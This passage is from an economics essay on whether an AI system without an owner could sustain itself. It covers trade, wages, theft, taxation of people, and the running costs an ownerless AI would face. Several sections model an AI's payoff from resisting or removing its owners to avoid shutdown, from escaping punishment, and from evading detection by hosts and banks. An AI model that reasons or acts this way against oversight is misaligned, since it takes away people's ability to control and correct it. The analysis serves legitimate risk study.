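where P is performance in the field, E is energy use over the model's life, C is economic cost, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Taken literally, the formula would often select bad models. One that gets half of its answers right for a tenth of the cost would beat one that gets 95% right. That might be acceptable for tagging holiday photographs but not for prescribing medicine. The paper does aim for expert-level performance, so it makes most sense to rule out every model below that level first and use the formula to choose among the rest.

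There is much less evidence about what buyers do. Tomašev and colleagues write that businesses often settle for cheaper models, but they give no figures. *Exstill* (2026), which reports good results for its own small models, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. Belcak and colleagues also estimated that, in three open frameworks for building agents, small models could handle 40% to 70% of the requests that went to large ones.

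That estimate shows how much work specialised systems could take, but also that the people who built those frameworks had sent the work to large models anyway. They may have preferred connecting and maintaining only one model, or the savings may have been too small to bother with. The frameworks are a small and technical sample, but they give reason to doubt that the cheapest adequate tool always gets chosen.

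Buyers could use a general agent and single-task tools together. Most steps in an agent's work are narrow and repetitive, such as filling in one request in a fixed format, so a general model can plan a job and pass those steps to small models. The small models could then do most of the work by volume. An unconstrained system might be well suited to planning, but that is also where its failures would do the buyer the most damage.

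## Whether a far more capable system would gain from trade with people

A system that beat people at every task might still do better by trading with them than by doing everything itself. Economists call the reason comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than a trading partner would. David Ricardo used the idea two centuries ago to explain why a country might import cloth that it could make with less labour at home. If his argument carries over to superintelligence, even a system that nobody controls would have a reason to buy from people.

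### Gains from trade

Suppose that in an hour a superintelligent system can make 1,000 designs or mine 100 units of ore, while a person can make 1 design or mine 5 units. The system is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 designs for each unit of ore it mines, while the person gives up only 0.2 of a design. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in ore, and both gain if the person trades ore to the system for between 0.2 and 10 designs a unit.

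If one unit of ore sells for 2 designs, a person who mines 5 units in an hour can trade them for 10 designs, ten times as many as the person could have drawn in that hour. The system makes those 10 designs in 36 seconds. It would have needed 3 minutes to mine the ore, so the trade saves it 2 minutes and 24 seconds.

The savings add up if many people trade. A million people mining for an hour could spare the system up to 50,000 hours of its own time. But the system also has to bargain with each of them, inspect the ore and arrange transport. An hour of one person's mining can never save it more than 3 minutes, however little it pays, so it won't bother if dealing with that person uses up more than that. For a system ten times as good at both jobs, the comparative advantage would be exactly the same and the most it could save would be 18 seconds. (It might bargain faster too, or leave the bargaining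 to cheaper software.)

All of this depends on the system's time being scarce. If it could run as many copies of itself as it liked at no cost, 3 minutes would be worth nothing to it.

### When trade does not cover a person's upkeep

Even a trade that benefits both sides may not pay a person enough to live on. People need land and energy for food, housing and heating, and machines can use both. Suppose a person mines 40 units of ore a day, while the land and energy that keep the person alive could run machines producing 60 units a day after their other costs. A system that pays for land and energy, rather than taking them, would offer up to 60 units a day for them. If several buyers compete, the rent approaches 60 units, which a person earning 40 can't afford. A higher price for ore doesn't help, because it raises the rent and the person's pay by the same proportion.

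The outcome is different if the person owns the land. They can stay on it, and if they own twice as much, they can rent out half for 60 units of ore a day and live well on the other half. Comparative advantage explains why both sides gain from specialising, but how much each can buy also depends on what each owned beforehand.

Horses are the usual warning against relying on comparative advantage. They kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the motor car arrived, but city land and the time people spent looking after them had become more valuable in other uses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer of them. The analogy is imperfect because people, unlike horses, can own property and vote.

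*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that the theory rests on simplifying assumptions that fail far from the setting it was made for. An important one here is that each of Ricardo's countries has its own workers and land, and neither can convert the other's into more of its own. This assumption doesn't hold for a system that can turn farmland into data centres.

### What stays scarce

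In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but thinks well-paid work could survive because compute is scarce and only AI needs it. In his example, some amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce $200 from the same appointment. The total is $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, but less than $1,200 if they swap, because the doctor would produce less at engineering than at medicine.

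Smith doesn't think that cheap computing would defeat this argument. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more on whatever AI does best, which makes compute too valuable to use on less valuable tasks. He makes an exception for energy, because people need it too. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stressed that his claim had always depended on some limit that applies to AI but not to people, and he favoured laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

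A shortage of compute protects people only because they don't run on it. An AI system less capable than its rivals would also have a comparative advantage in something, but it needs the same chips they do. If a newer system can earn $5 an hour on a chip and an older one can earn $3, the chip's owner will charge about $5, which the older system can't afford. Comparative advantage therefore does little to help an unconstrained system that is less capable than its rivals, unless it has chips that nobody else can use.

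The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, also treats compute as the scarce input but doesn't expect pay to keep rising. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work if given enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production might be an example of the first, and arts and crafts of the second. If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

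Y = v × (Q + Σ cₛHₛ)

where Q is the total supply of compute, v is the output from one unit of it, Hₛ is the number of people with skill s, and cₛ is the compute it would take to do one such person's work. The sum runs over all skills. Each person adds v × cₛ to output, and in a competitive market that is the wage. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than the compute to replace them would cost, or somebody would automate it.

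In the mining example, an hour of a person's work replaces 3 minutes of the system's. Under Restrepo's rule, the person would earn a twentieth of what an hour of the system's work costs, which is $5 if that hour costs $100 and 5 cents if it costs $1.

Restrepo also explains why the system wouldn't leave all the mining to people. The supply of compute grows and the number of people doesn't, so if only people mined, the economy would end up with ever more designs and the same amount of ore. Once the system mines too, the price of ore settles at 10 designs, which is what the system gives up by mining the ore itself. The person then earns 50 designs an hour, the whole gain from the trade, and the system is indifferent between buying the ore and mining it. So in a competitive market, a far more capable system might gain almost nothing from trading with people, though people would gain from trading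 with it. If the system were the only buyer, it could hold the price down near 0.2 designs and keep nearly all of the gain.

The whole gain would in any case become a tiny part of the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁸ come to 8 × 10²⁷, so people would earn less than a trillionth of a trillionth of all income. That day is a long way off, however. He puts present capacity at 10²¹ operations a second, which would have to grow eight-million-fold to match all those brains. (Comparing brains with chips in this way assumes that AI software becomes as efficient as the brain, which nobody knows.)

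Smith and Restrepo disagree about the price of compute. Smith expects it to rise with society's wealth, raising wages as it does. In Restrepo's model it settles at the fixed value v, because the supply of compute grows with the rest of the economy. Smith's evidence is Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But newer factories also make far better chips. According to Restrepo's figures, the world's computing capacity has risen a million-fold since 1980, so expensive factories haven't made compute scarcer. Compute may still run short for years at a time if demand grows faster than companies can open factories.

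Another economist, Anton Korinek, built a model with Donghyun Suh in which people do a shrinking set of tasks that machines can't yet do. Wages stay high as long as labour is scarce compared with capital. Once automation passes a threshold, which can happen before machines have taken over every task, labour stops being scarce and wages fall sharply, though not to zero. *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by Korinek, gives the same sequence and adds that the economy could then run perfectly well without people. High wages today are therefore weak evidence about future wages.

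Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, assumes that land or energy stays scarce whatever anyone invests. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

A is the level of technology, L is labour (human or artificial), K is capital such as factories and railways, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c measure how strongly output responds to labour, capital and land. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of s and land stays the same, the wage is divided by sᶜ. If c is 0.1, for example, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital roughly halves the wage, and A would have to roughly double to restore it.

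Barnett thinks that better technology may well keep wages up for many years, even as AI workers multiply. But technology can't improve forever, since productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, each additional AI worker pushes wages down. In an economy of people alone, wages stop falling at subsistence, because hungry populations shrink. With AI workers, they stop falling at the cost of running an AI, which may be much lower than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

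Smith would accept most of that reasoning, and Barnett accepts comparative advantage. They disagree about whether something other than energy will keep compute hard to make. If so, converting a wheat field into a data centre gains little, and people can outbid machines for the wheat. If chips become so easy to make that only energy and land limit them, people who live on wages will owe more than they earn, like the miner who earns 40 and owes 60.

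Low wages needn't mean poverty. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded a company that aims to automate jobs, expect most people to live on investment income and be much better off. That depends on people owning the machines, or at least the land under them. Smith made the same assumption, and one of his worries was that AI might demand to own its own means of production. An unconstrained system would keep what it earned. People could still share in its success by charging it rent, as long as it respected their title to the land.

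### A model in which superintelligence is useless

These economists all expect some trade between people and machines, even if it pays badly. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that there might be none. In its model, each agent, human or AI, holds some money. Every round, the agent divides its money in fixed proportions between its own production and other agents' products. With two agents, A spends a share p of its money on B's products, and B spends a share q of its money on A's. The model records these shares in a spending matrix.

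| | Share of A's money | Share of B's money |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to A | 1 − p | q |
| Goes to B | p | 1 − q |

Multiplying this matrix by what the two agents hold now gives what they will hold next round. No money enters or leaves, so in the long run the payments in each direction balance, and A holds on average a fraction q/(p + q) of all the money. Let a be the value to A of a dollar spent on its own production, and b the value to A of a dollar spent on B's products. With the total amount of money set to 1, A's long-run utility per round is

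V = q × (pb + (1 − p)a) / (p + q)

Suppose that, to A, its own production is worth 1 per dollar and B's products are worth 1.5, and that B spends everything it has on A, so that q = 1. If A also spends everything on B, it holds half of the money on average and gets 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 a round. If A buys nothing, it ends up with all the money and gets 1 a round. A therefore does better by refusing to buy products that are worth 50% more than its own.

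| Share of its money A spends on B | B's products worth 1.5 | Worth 2 | Worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 0.83 | 1 | 1.33 |
| All | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |

In general, spending more on B raises A's utility only if q × (b − a) is greater than a. Since q is at most 1, B's products must be worth at least twice as much to A as A's own products. The same condition applies to B. In equilibrium, neither agent could gain by changing only its own spending. Cai and colleagues conclude that two agents trade in equilibrium only if each at least doubles its utility per dollar by buying from the other. Even then they may not trade, because an agent that starts buying from a partner who never buys back will run out of money.

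Their result about superintelligence, Theorem 6, considers two "more powerful" AI agents and two "less capable" humans, and assumes that every buyer gets more utility per dollar from either AI than from either human. An AI never buys from a human, because it could spend the same money on its own production, get more for it and keep the money. A human who bought from an AI would therefore never get the money back, and would end with nothing. So the two groups don't trade in any equilibrium, and the humans get no benefit from the AIs.

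### What survives when prices adjust

In the two-agent case, trade can make both agents better off. If neither A nor B buys, each keeps the half of the money it started with and gets 0.5 a round. If both spend everything on each other and both value the products at 1.5, each gets 0.75. Trade breaks down because A could get 1 by selling without ever buying, while B kept spending its whole income on A until it had nothing left.

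In a real economy, B would react, perhaps by cutting its prices, spending less or offering to swap goods directly. A central bank could also issue more money. A, for its part, would be giving up its products for money it never spent, which is hard to square with A being selfish. Cai and colleagues rule out all of these reactions by holding the total amount of money, prices and spending shares constant. They leave a growing money supply, different types of product and short-term benefits for later work.

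Money also has an odd role in the model, because how much an agent produces for itself depends on how much money it holds. A gardener with no money can still grow vegetables, but in the model she would get nothing. Cai and colleagues suggest treating this production as purchases from a hidden supplier who always spends the money back with the agent. One can also treat the money as land or energy, which an agent does need for its own production and can lose permanently by trading it away.

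The requirement that trade at least double each agent's utility therefore no longer applies once people can swap goods. When the miner exchanges 5 units of ore for 10 designs, no money changes hands, so neither side can hoard it. Both gain at any price between 0.2 and 10 designs, even if the gain is only 1%.

Theorem 6 also fails, because its premise is in effect that people charge too much for everything they sell and never lower their prices. If a person sells ore for 2 designs a unit, the system gives up only a fifth of what it would give up by mining the ore itself, so it gains from the trade even though people are worse at mining.

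Some of the paper's conclusions hold up better. One is that an agent should consider both what it gets for its payments and whether the money comes back to it. In one of the paper's examples, the first agent can buy from a second that offers 9.8 units of utility per dollar but spends only 1% of its money on the first agent's products, or from a third that offers 1 unit per dollar but spends half of its money on them. By the paper's formulas, buying from the third is only slightly better, at 0.274 a round compared with 0.271. If prices were flexible, a shortage of returning money would normally correct itself, because whoever ran short would become a cheaper supplier. The shortage would still matter to people who sold their land to pay for a system's products. If they then earned too little to buy it back, they would end up like the agent with no money.

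People could also keep trading with one another if a superintelligent system wanted nothing from them. The system would be useless to them, in the words of the paper's title, but they would be no poorer than before it existed, as long as they still had the land and energy they were already using.

### Human, mixed and AI firms

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper by three researchers at Google DeepMind, models an economy with flexible prices and wages. It examines which firms survive when companies can hire people, rent any number of copies of an AI, or use both. The model separates competence, which is skill at the work itself, from coordination, which is how well workers combine as a firm grows.

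A team of people can outperform an AI that is better than any one of them. Suppose that producing software takes coding and writing, and that a coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while a writer has the reverse. Imas and colleagues measure a firm's competence by the harmonic mean of its average skills, which penalises weak spots. A coder or a writer alone scores 1.8. Together they average 5 at each task, so they score 5. An AI with a skill of 3 at both tasks would score 3, which is more than either person alone but less than the pair.

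Coordination determines the best size for a firm. In their worked example, output per worker peaks at

m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

workers, where c is the workers' average coordination. At 0.75 the best size is 6, at 0.95 it is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. People stay below 1 on average because of the limited attention and separate interests that keep human firms small, and copies of one AI might escape most of this.

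Imas and colleagues then place 14 people in an economy with two markets. Twelve are specialists (six coders and six writers), and two are coordinators, who are poor at coding and writing but good at helping others work together. The deep market can absorb any amount of output, while buyers in the niche market want at most 200 units. One copy of the AI costs 1 to run, and a person who doesn't work gets 0.25. Without AI, specialists earn 4.15 and coordinators earn 2.41.

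| What the AI is like | Deep market | Niche market | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About average for a person in both abilities | Human firms, and AI firms with a few people | AI firms | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| More competent than anyone, average coordination | AI firms with human coordinators | Human and AI firms | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Average competence, coordination above 1 | One giant AI firm | Human and mixed firms | 0.41 | 0.25 |
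| More competent than anyone, coordination above 1 | One giant AI firm | Human and AI firms | 0.27 | No jobs |

People last longest in the niche market because a giant firm's low costs come from its size, and a small market doesn't buy enough for the firm to grow. An unconstrained system may also last longest there, because if it entered a deep market late, it would face an established giant with far lower costs. The giant's advantage is smaller in a niche market.

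Whether people and AI share a firm depends on how their abilities fit together. If they are equally good at coordination but have complementary skills, as the coder and the writer do, mixed firms outcompete the others. If they have the same skills but people coordinate much better, adding AI copies to a human firm makes it coordinate worse, and separate human and AI firms coexist. If the AI is better than any possible team of people at everything and costs no more than they do, only AI firms remain.

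Present-day AI agents still coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that a team's output grows as its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents increases output by only about 40% to 60%. The estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is a main reason for using many agents. If AI improves mainly in competence, the model predicts that firms will stay small and employ people who are good at managing. Near the threshold of 1, a modest improvement in coordination could suddenly change large markets, and tests of a single AI wouldn't reveal this in advance.

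Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios and not forecasts. Their superintelligence scenario covers an AI only just past the threshold, and they make no claim about human employment if the AI improves further.

The results also depend heavily on how much people need to be paid. When Imas and colleagues raise the value of not working from 0.25 to 1, which equals the cost of running one copy of the AI, people drop out at much lower levels of AI ability. With the AI's coordination at 0.96, the number of specialists in a mixed firm falls gradually from about 4.6 to none as the AI's competence rises from 3 to 3.3. With its competence at 4, all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once when its coordination passes about 0.85. In both cases the AI is still less competent than a balanced team of people, who score 5.

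The model doesn't include land or food, but living costs would have much the same effect as a better alternative to working. The specialists who still have jobs alongside a superintelligent AI earn 0.27. If food and housing cost a person as much as running one copy of the AI, that wage would cover about a quarter of the bill.

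## When taking pays better than trading

A system can keep running without customers if it can take enough of what other people produce. A tapeworm sells nothing to its host, but it has a niche for as long as the host eats. In the earlier example, a system that cost $100 a day to run could no longer cover its costs when a cheaper rival pushed down the price of its work. If it could take 50 cents a day from each of 250 households, it would collect $125 and stay running whatever its rivals charged. The sceptics' fourth premise, that a rival will do the work more cheaply, does not apply to such a system because it does not sell any work.

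But a system that lives by taking needs its victims to keep producing, so it might take less than it could. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) works out when this restraint would benefit the system. The system he models gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that people own. He considers four settings, starting with the one in which people have the most power over the system. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a blog post about the paper, presents it as a start on a literature rather than the final word.

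### When people can punish theft

In the mildest setting, people have a government strong enough to punish the system. The system chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. Let S be what the system gains from a theft that people ignore, E what it gains from buying, and −P what it gets if it steals and people punish it. (These letters have different meanings from those in the earlier cost condition.) The system does best if it steals and nobody responds, and worst if somebody does:

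S > E > −P

The outcome depends on whether people would carry out the threat, which they will if punishing a theft costs them less than tolerating it. Suppose punishment costs people 3, because it means cutting the power to a data centre that other businesses use. They would punish a theft that cost them 5, so the system would buy the zinc, but they would ignore a theft that cost them 2, so the system would steal it. Thompson compares this to how societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. A million thefts of 2 would add up, though, so people who expected them would have a reason to punish the first few at a loss.

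Punishment deters only a system that has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that the law treats AI systems as their developers' property. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. A system that expects its owner to switch it off however well it behaves has little to fear from further penalties. In their model, humans and the AI therefore each do best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

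One proposal is to give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Courts could then enforce billions of small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. They couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because nobody would be left to sue, but an attack would end all the bargains and the gains from them. Suppose an attack would gain the system 20 units of value once, while trade gains it 2 units a year. The system does better by trading if it expects more than ten years of trade and values later gains almost as much as immediate ones.

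Such rights would give a system without an owner a legal way to earn money. They would work only while people still had something to sell and courts could enforce contracts against the system.

### When people can leave

In the second setting, the system is too strong for any government, but it has equally strong rivals. Each can take what it likes in its own territory and nothing from the others' territories. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The encounter repeats indefinitely, and in each period the system can buy zinc, steal all of it, or skim, which means taking little enough that people stay.

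S is again the payoff from stealing everything and E the payoff from buying. T is the payoff from skimming, and s is what the system can steal in each period after people have moved. Thompson ranks them

S > T > s > E

People stay if the system skims, and if it ever steals everything they leave for good. So the system can have T in every period, or S once and s in every period after that. How it compares the two depends on its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next period is worth 9 now. Skimming for ever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Skimming is therefore at least as good as stealing if

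T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the patience condition:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 10, T is 4 and s is 2. The condition becomes 8δ ≥ 6, so the system skims if its discount factor is at least 0.75. Compared with skimming, stealing everything gains the system 6 at once but loses it 2 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.75, those later losses are worth exactly 6 today. A system with a discount factor of 0.9 values skimming at 40 and stealing at 28, so it skims. At 0.5, it values skimming at 8 and stealing at 12, so it steals.

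The system never buys zinc, however patient it is, because skimming brings in 4 a period and buying brings in less than 2. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which systems compete for people by taking less from them. People keep more than they would under a thief with no rivals, but nobody pays them for what they lose.

### When people have no way out

People may be unable to leave because one system has no serious rivals, or because rival systems collude. In that case, Thompson relies on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory has an "encompassing interest" in what the territory produces. People who lose everything this year have little reason to produce much next year, so the system's later takings fall to s even though nobody has moved. The system can avoid this by taking T as a tax and leaving people enough to make work worthwhile.

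The payoff ranking and patience condition are the same, so the threshold is again 0.75 and the system again never trades. That result depends on assuming that taxing yields more than buying. If people made far more zinc when paid for it, buying could be worth more than 4, and the system would buy zinc instead. Thompson allows for something close to this when he says that the system might promise to limit its taxes so that people would produce more.

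The system has another reason to limit what it takes, because it needs resources to keep running. Suppose it needs 3 units per period. If it taxes, it takes in 4 per period and can run for as long as people keep working. If it steals everything, it saves 7 in the first period but loses 1 in each later period, so it runs out after eight periods. A system that takes too much may therefore enter a niche but fail to persist there, even without a rival.

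Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient owner would give the people it owned food, healthcare and education if that increased its income over time. But this motive gives the owner no reason to look after anyone too old or too ill to work.

### A single encounter

In the last setting, a system may get only one chance to take from a group of people, perhaps because many other systems have claims on the same zinc. Thompson borrows this case from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People decide how much to produce before the system acts. They know the system would steal any surplus, so they produce only enough for themselves.

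The system now has three options. It can steal the little there is, which is worth s. It can leave people alone and use its time elsewhere, which is worth I. Or it can pay now for zinc that they will produce later, which is worth βE, where β is its discount factor for the time between payment and delivery. The ranking is S > E > I > s, so the system pays in advance if

β ≥ I/E

If buying is worth 5 and leaving people alone is worth 3, the threshold for β is 0.6. A system with a β of 0.8 values buying at 4, so it buys, while one with a β of 0.5 values it at 2.5 and leaves people alone.

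In this setting, a system that could steal at will buys from people instead, because there is nothing worth stealing. This works only if people can keep what the system pays them, so it could pay with a cure for a disease but not with gold, which it could take back. The system must also be unable to force people to work, since if it could make them dig zinc, it would have no need to pay them. Thompson ranks buying above stealing from people who have little in this setting, although he ranked it lower than that in the previous two.

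He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot punish the system, they cannot exit, and the system is impatient. That follows from the model, but the model omits some of what a powerful system could do.

### Whether people are worth more than the resources they use

In Thompson's model, the system can take people's zinc but can't replace them. He expects it to value their output because of comparative advantage, since its own computing power would be better spent on harder problems. But the miner in the earlier example produced 40 units of ore a day and used land and energy that could have run machines producing 60. A system could get 60 units a day by evicting him and running the machines, but less than 40 by taxing him, because he needs some of his output to live.

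If evicting people and installing machines has an upfront cost but brings in more each period than taxing them, a more patient system has more reason to do it. Suppose the switch costs 30 at once and brings in 6 a period, compared with 4 from taxing. The extra 2 a period is worth 2/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor, and this exceeds 30 if δ is above about 0.93.

| System's discount factor | What pays it best |
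|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | Stealing everything |
| 0.75 to about 0.93 | Taxing people |
| Above about 0.93 | Replacing people with machines |

Thompson argues that a superintelligent system would probably be very patient, because software has no natural lifespan. If so, the last row applies. The figures are invented, and if machines brought in less than 4 a period, no amount of patience would make eviction worthwhile. But his conclusion holds only if people produce more for the system than machines could with the same land and energy, and he gives no reason to expect that to stay true as machines improve.

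*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* takes the opposite view, that some superintelligence would use all the sunlight it could get. It argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This is a good reason to expect companies to keep building ambitious systems. Such a system's ability to take the sunlight would also depend on its rivals, but it would have little reason to leave any for people whose work was worth less to it than the energy.

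A self-sufficient system might want nothing that people own. Thompson thinks it would then have little reason to steal, though it might still do great harm through something like pollution, which people could pay it to stop. But if the system has no use for anything people have, they seem to have nothing to pay it with.

### Whether people can move, and where they would go

The threat of leaving works only if people can take much of their output with them, which is easier for a programmer than for the owner of a zinc mine. The less they can take with them, the higher s is, and the more patient the system must be before it will skim. With S at 10 and T at 4, the thresholds are as follows.

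| What the system can still steal each period after people leave (s) | Discount factor needed for skimming |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | About 0.86 |
| 3.5 | About 0.92 |
| 4 or more | None is high enough |

The system can also stop people from leaving, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall. A system that no government can punish could probably do this, and would gain if guarding the border cost less than the extra it could then take. People would then have to rely on its interest in their future output.

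People also need somewhere better to go, because a threat to leave won't work if every rival takes just as much. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it has less use for zinc, is more benevolent, or is better at stealing. Rivals have a reason to take less, since that attracts people, but they would all do better by agreeing not to compete. Copies of one model might find such an agreement easy to reach.

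In *Of Homo Economicus and Superintelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that superintelligent systems would constrain one another because they would have different aims and would all need physical resources. He expects an equilibrium that is Pareto optimal, meaning nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Even a world in which one paperclip-maximizing AI owned everything would meet that standard, because any zinc it gave back to people would mean fewer paperclips. Gans accepts that this result isn't enough to reassure anyone, and he also wants to protect human property and keep AI systems from owning physical things or using violence.

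### How shutdown changes the value of patience

A system that may not be around next year has less reason to protect next year's income. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) shows that a chance p of shutdown in each period lowers a system's effective discount factor from δ to δ(1 − p). In Thompson's example, a system with a discount factor of 0.99 would normally skim. With a 25% chance of shutdown each period, its effective discount factor would fall to 0.7425, just under the threshold, and it would steal everything. A risk of losing its territory to a newer system would have the same effect.

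A patient system also has more reason to get rid of whoever might shut it down. Suppose, as Saklakov does, that a system gets a reward of 1 and faces a 1% chance of shutdown in each period. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future is worth about 50 if it cooperates. If it spends one period removing the threat for good, its future is worth 99 minus the cost of the fight, so it will fight if the fight costs less than about 49. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 9.2 and fighting at most 9, so it wouldn't fight even if fighting cost nothing.

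The model assumes that the system always wins. If losing meant immediate shutdown, even the more patient system would need more than a 51% chance of winning to gain from a fight that cost it nothing. The risk of shutdown would deter a system only slightly stronger than its owners, but not one that was sure of beating them.

Thompson takes each setting as fixed, but a patient system has a reason to move from one to another. Suppose a system earns 1 a period by buying zinc while people can punish it, and could earn 4 by taxing them if they couldn't. With a discount factor of 0.95, the extra 3 a period is worth 60 today, so the system would give up as much as 60 to escape punishment. More patience would lead it to rule more moderately, but would also give it more reason to seek power in the first place.

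### Why a system might avoid gathering power

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) asks whether an AI would build up the power to take things at all. He models a "jungle economy", in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. If an AI is stronger than every person and can always use more resources, the only equilibrium is that it takes everything. If it can make paperclips only from certain metals, it leaves other resources alone until its research finds a use for them.

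The AI starts with no power and has to spend resources to get it. Suppose that people own 100 units of resources in equal shares, and that gaining enough strength to overpower a fraction y of them, starting with the weakest, requires 40y² units. Overpowering everyone uses 40 units and brings in 100. Even the strongest person owns more than the additional resources needed to overpower them, so the AI takes everything. If the AI needs 80y² units instead, it stops after the weakest 62.5%, because overpowering anyone stronger would use more than that person owns.

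Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with narrower goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gathering it. The paperclip maker would then face the same control problem that people face. The power-gathering AI would have different interests, would want more than its maker owns, and would be stronger. It would take the paperclip maker's resources to gather more power, and no paperclips would get made. A superintelligent paperclip maker would foresee this and leave the power-gathering AI switched off. It could still create research AIs, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them.

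An AI that held back in this way could get resources only through voluntary trade, so it would need customers, and the sceptics' fourth premise would apply to it again. Gans's argument therefore supports part of the assumption missing from the sceptics' case, that an unconstrained system couldn't support itself by taking resources.

The paperclip maker might try to avoid the problem by telling the new AI to hand over whatever it gathered and then stop. Gans (2018), in *AI and the paperclip problem*, replies that the new AI could never be certain its maker would not need more, so it would keep gathering power. But he acknowledges that the optimistic result fails if an AI can improve itself directly or solve the control problem with complete confidence. He adds that the greater danger may be a person who deliberately creates an AI to acquire power.

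Thompson sets the argument aside by assuming a system strong enough to control its subordinates. He doesn't show that such a system is possible. Even a system stronger than every government might fail to control a subordinate as capable as itself. Exact copies could be safer, since a copy that wants the same paperclips has no reason to oppose the original. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. If so, an AI that improves itself directly still has to solve a form of the control problem. But an AI that has learned to improve itself without changing its goals may also know how to build loyal subordinates.

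The paperclip maker in Gans's model is certain to lose everything if it switches on the power-gathering AI. A real system would face only a chance of that loss. Suppose it has 5 units of resources and would have 100 if the new AI stayed loyal and none if it didn't. On average, it gains by switching the AI on unless the chance of betrayal is above 95%. If it started with 60 units, it would gain only if that chance was below 40%. A system with a good income from customers therefore has more reason to hold back than one that is about to run out of money.

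## Whether a system without an owner could earn its running costs

A system that cannot or will not take what it needs has to sell enough work to pay for its hardware. Trials in which AI agents tried to run shops and complete freelance projects give some evidence of how hard this is. In all of these trials, though, a company did things for the agent that a system without an owner would have to do itself.

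### A running-cost budget

A system on rented chips pays by the hour whether or not it has customers. It also risks being found out. If a hosting company or a bank shuts it down, it loses rent it has paid in advance, money in its accounts, and whatever it would have earned before starting again elsewhere. Over a day, it breaks even if

w × h ≥ 24r + qL

where w is the pay for an hour of work, h is the number of hours it sells, r is the hourly rent, q is the chance of detection and shutdown that day, and L is the loss if that happens. An hour of work here means work that would take a person an hour, since a system may finish it much faster.

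The average project in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a test of AI on real freelance projects, cost $632.60 and took a professional 28.9 hours, which works out to pay of about $22 an hour.

Rents vary with the chip, the contract and the market, so the ones used here are only illustrative. If a large model needs a server with eight chips at $3 an hour each, the rent is $24 an hour, or $576 a day. A 1% daily chance of a shutdown that would cost the system $10,000 adds an expected loss of $100 a day. The system would then have to earn $676 a day, which means selling about 31 hours of work at $22 an hour.

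| Rent per chip per hour | Daily cost, including expected loss | Hours to sell at $22 | Hours to sell at $11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $388 | 18 | 35 |
| $3 | $676 | 31 | 61 |
| $6 | $1,252 | 57 | 114 |

The system could sell 31 hours of work in a 24-hour day because one server can do several jobs at once. Current models also take minutes to finish some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. It would be harder to find clients every day who will accept that much work and pay for it.

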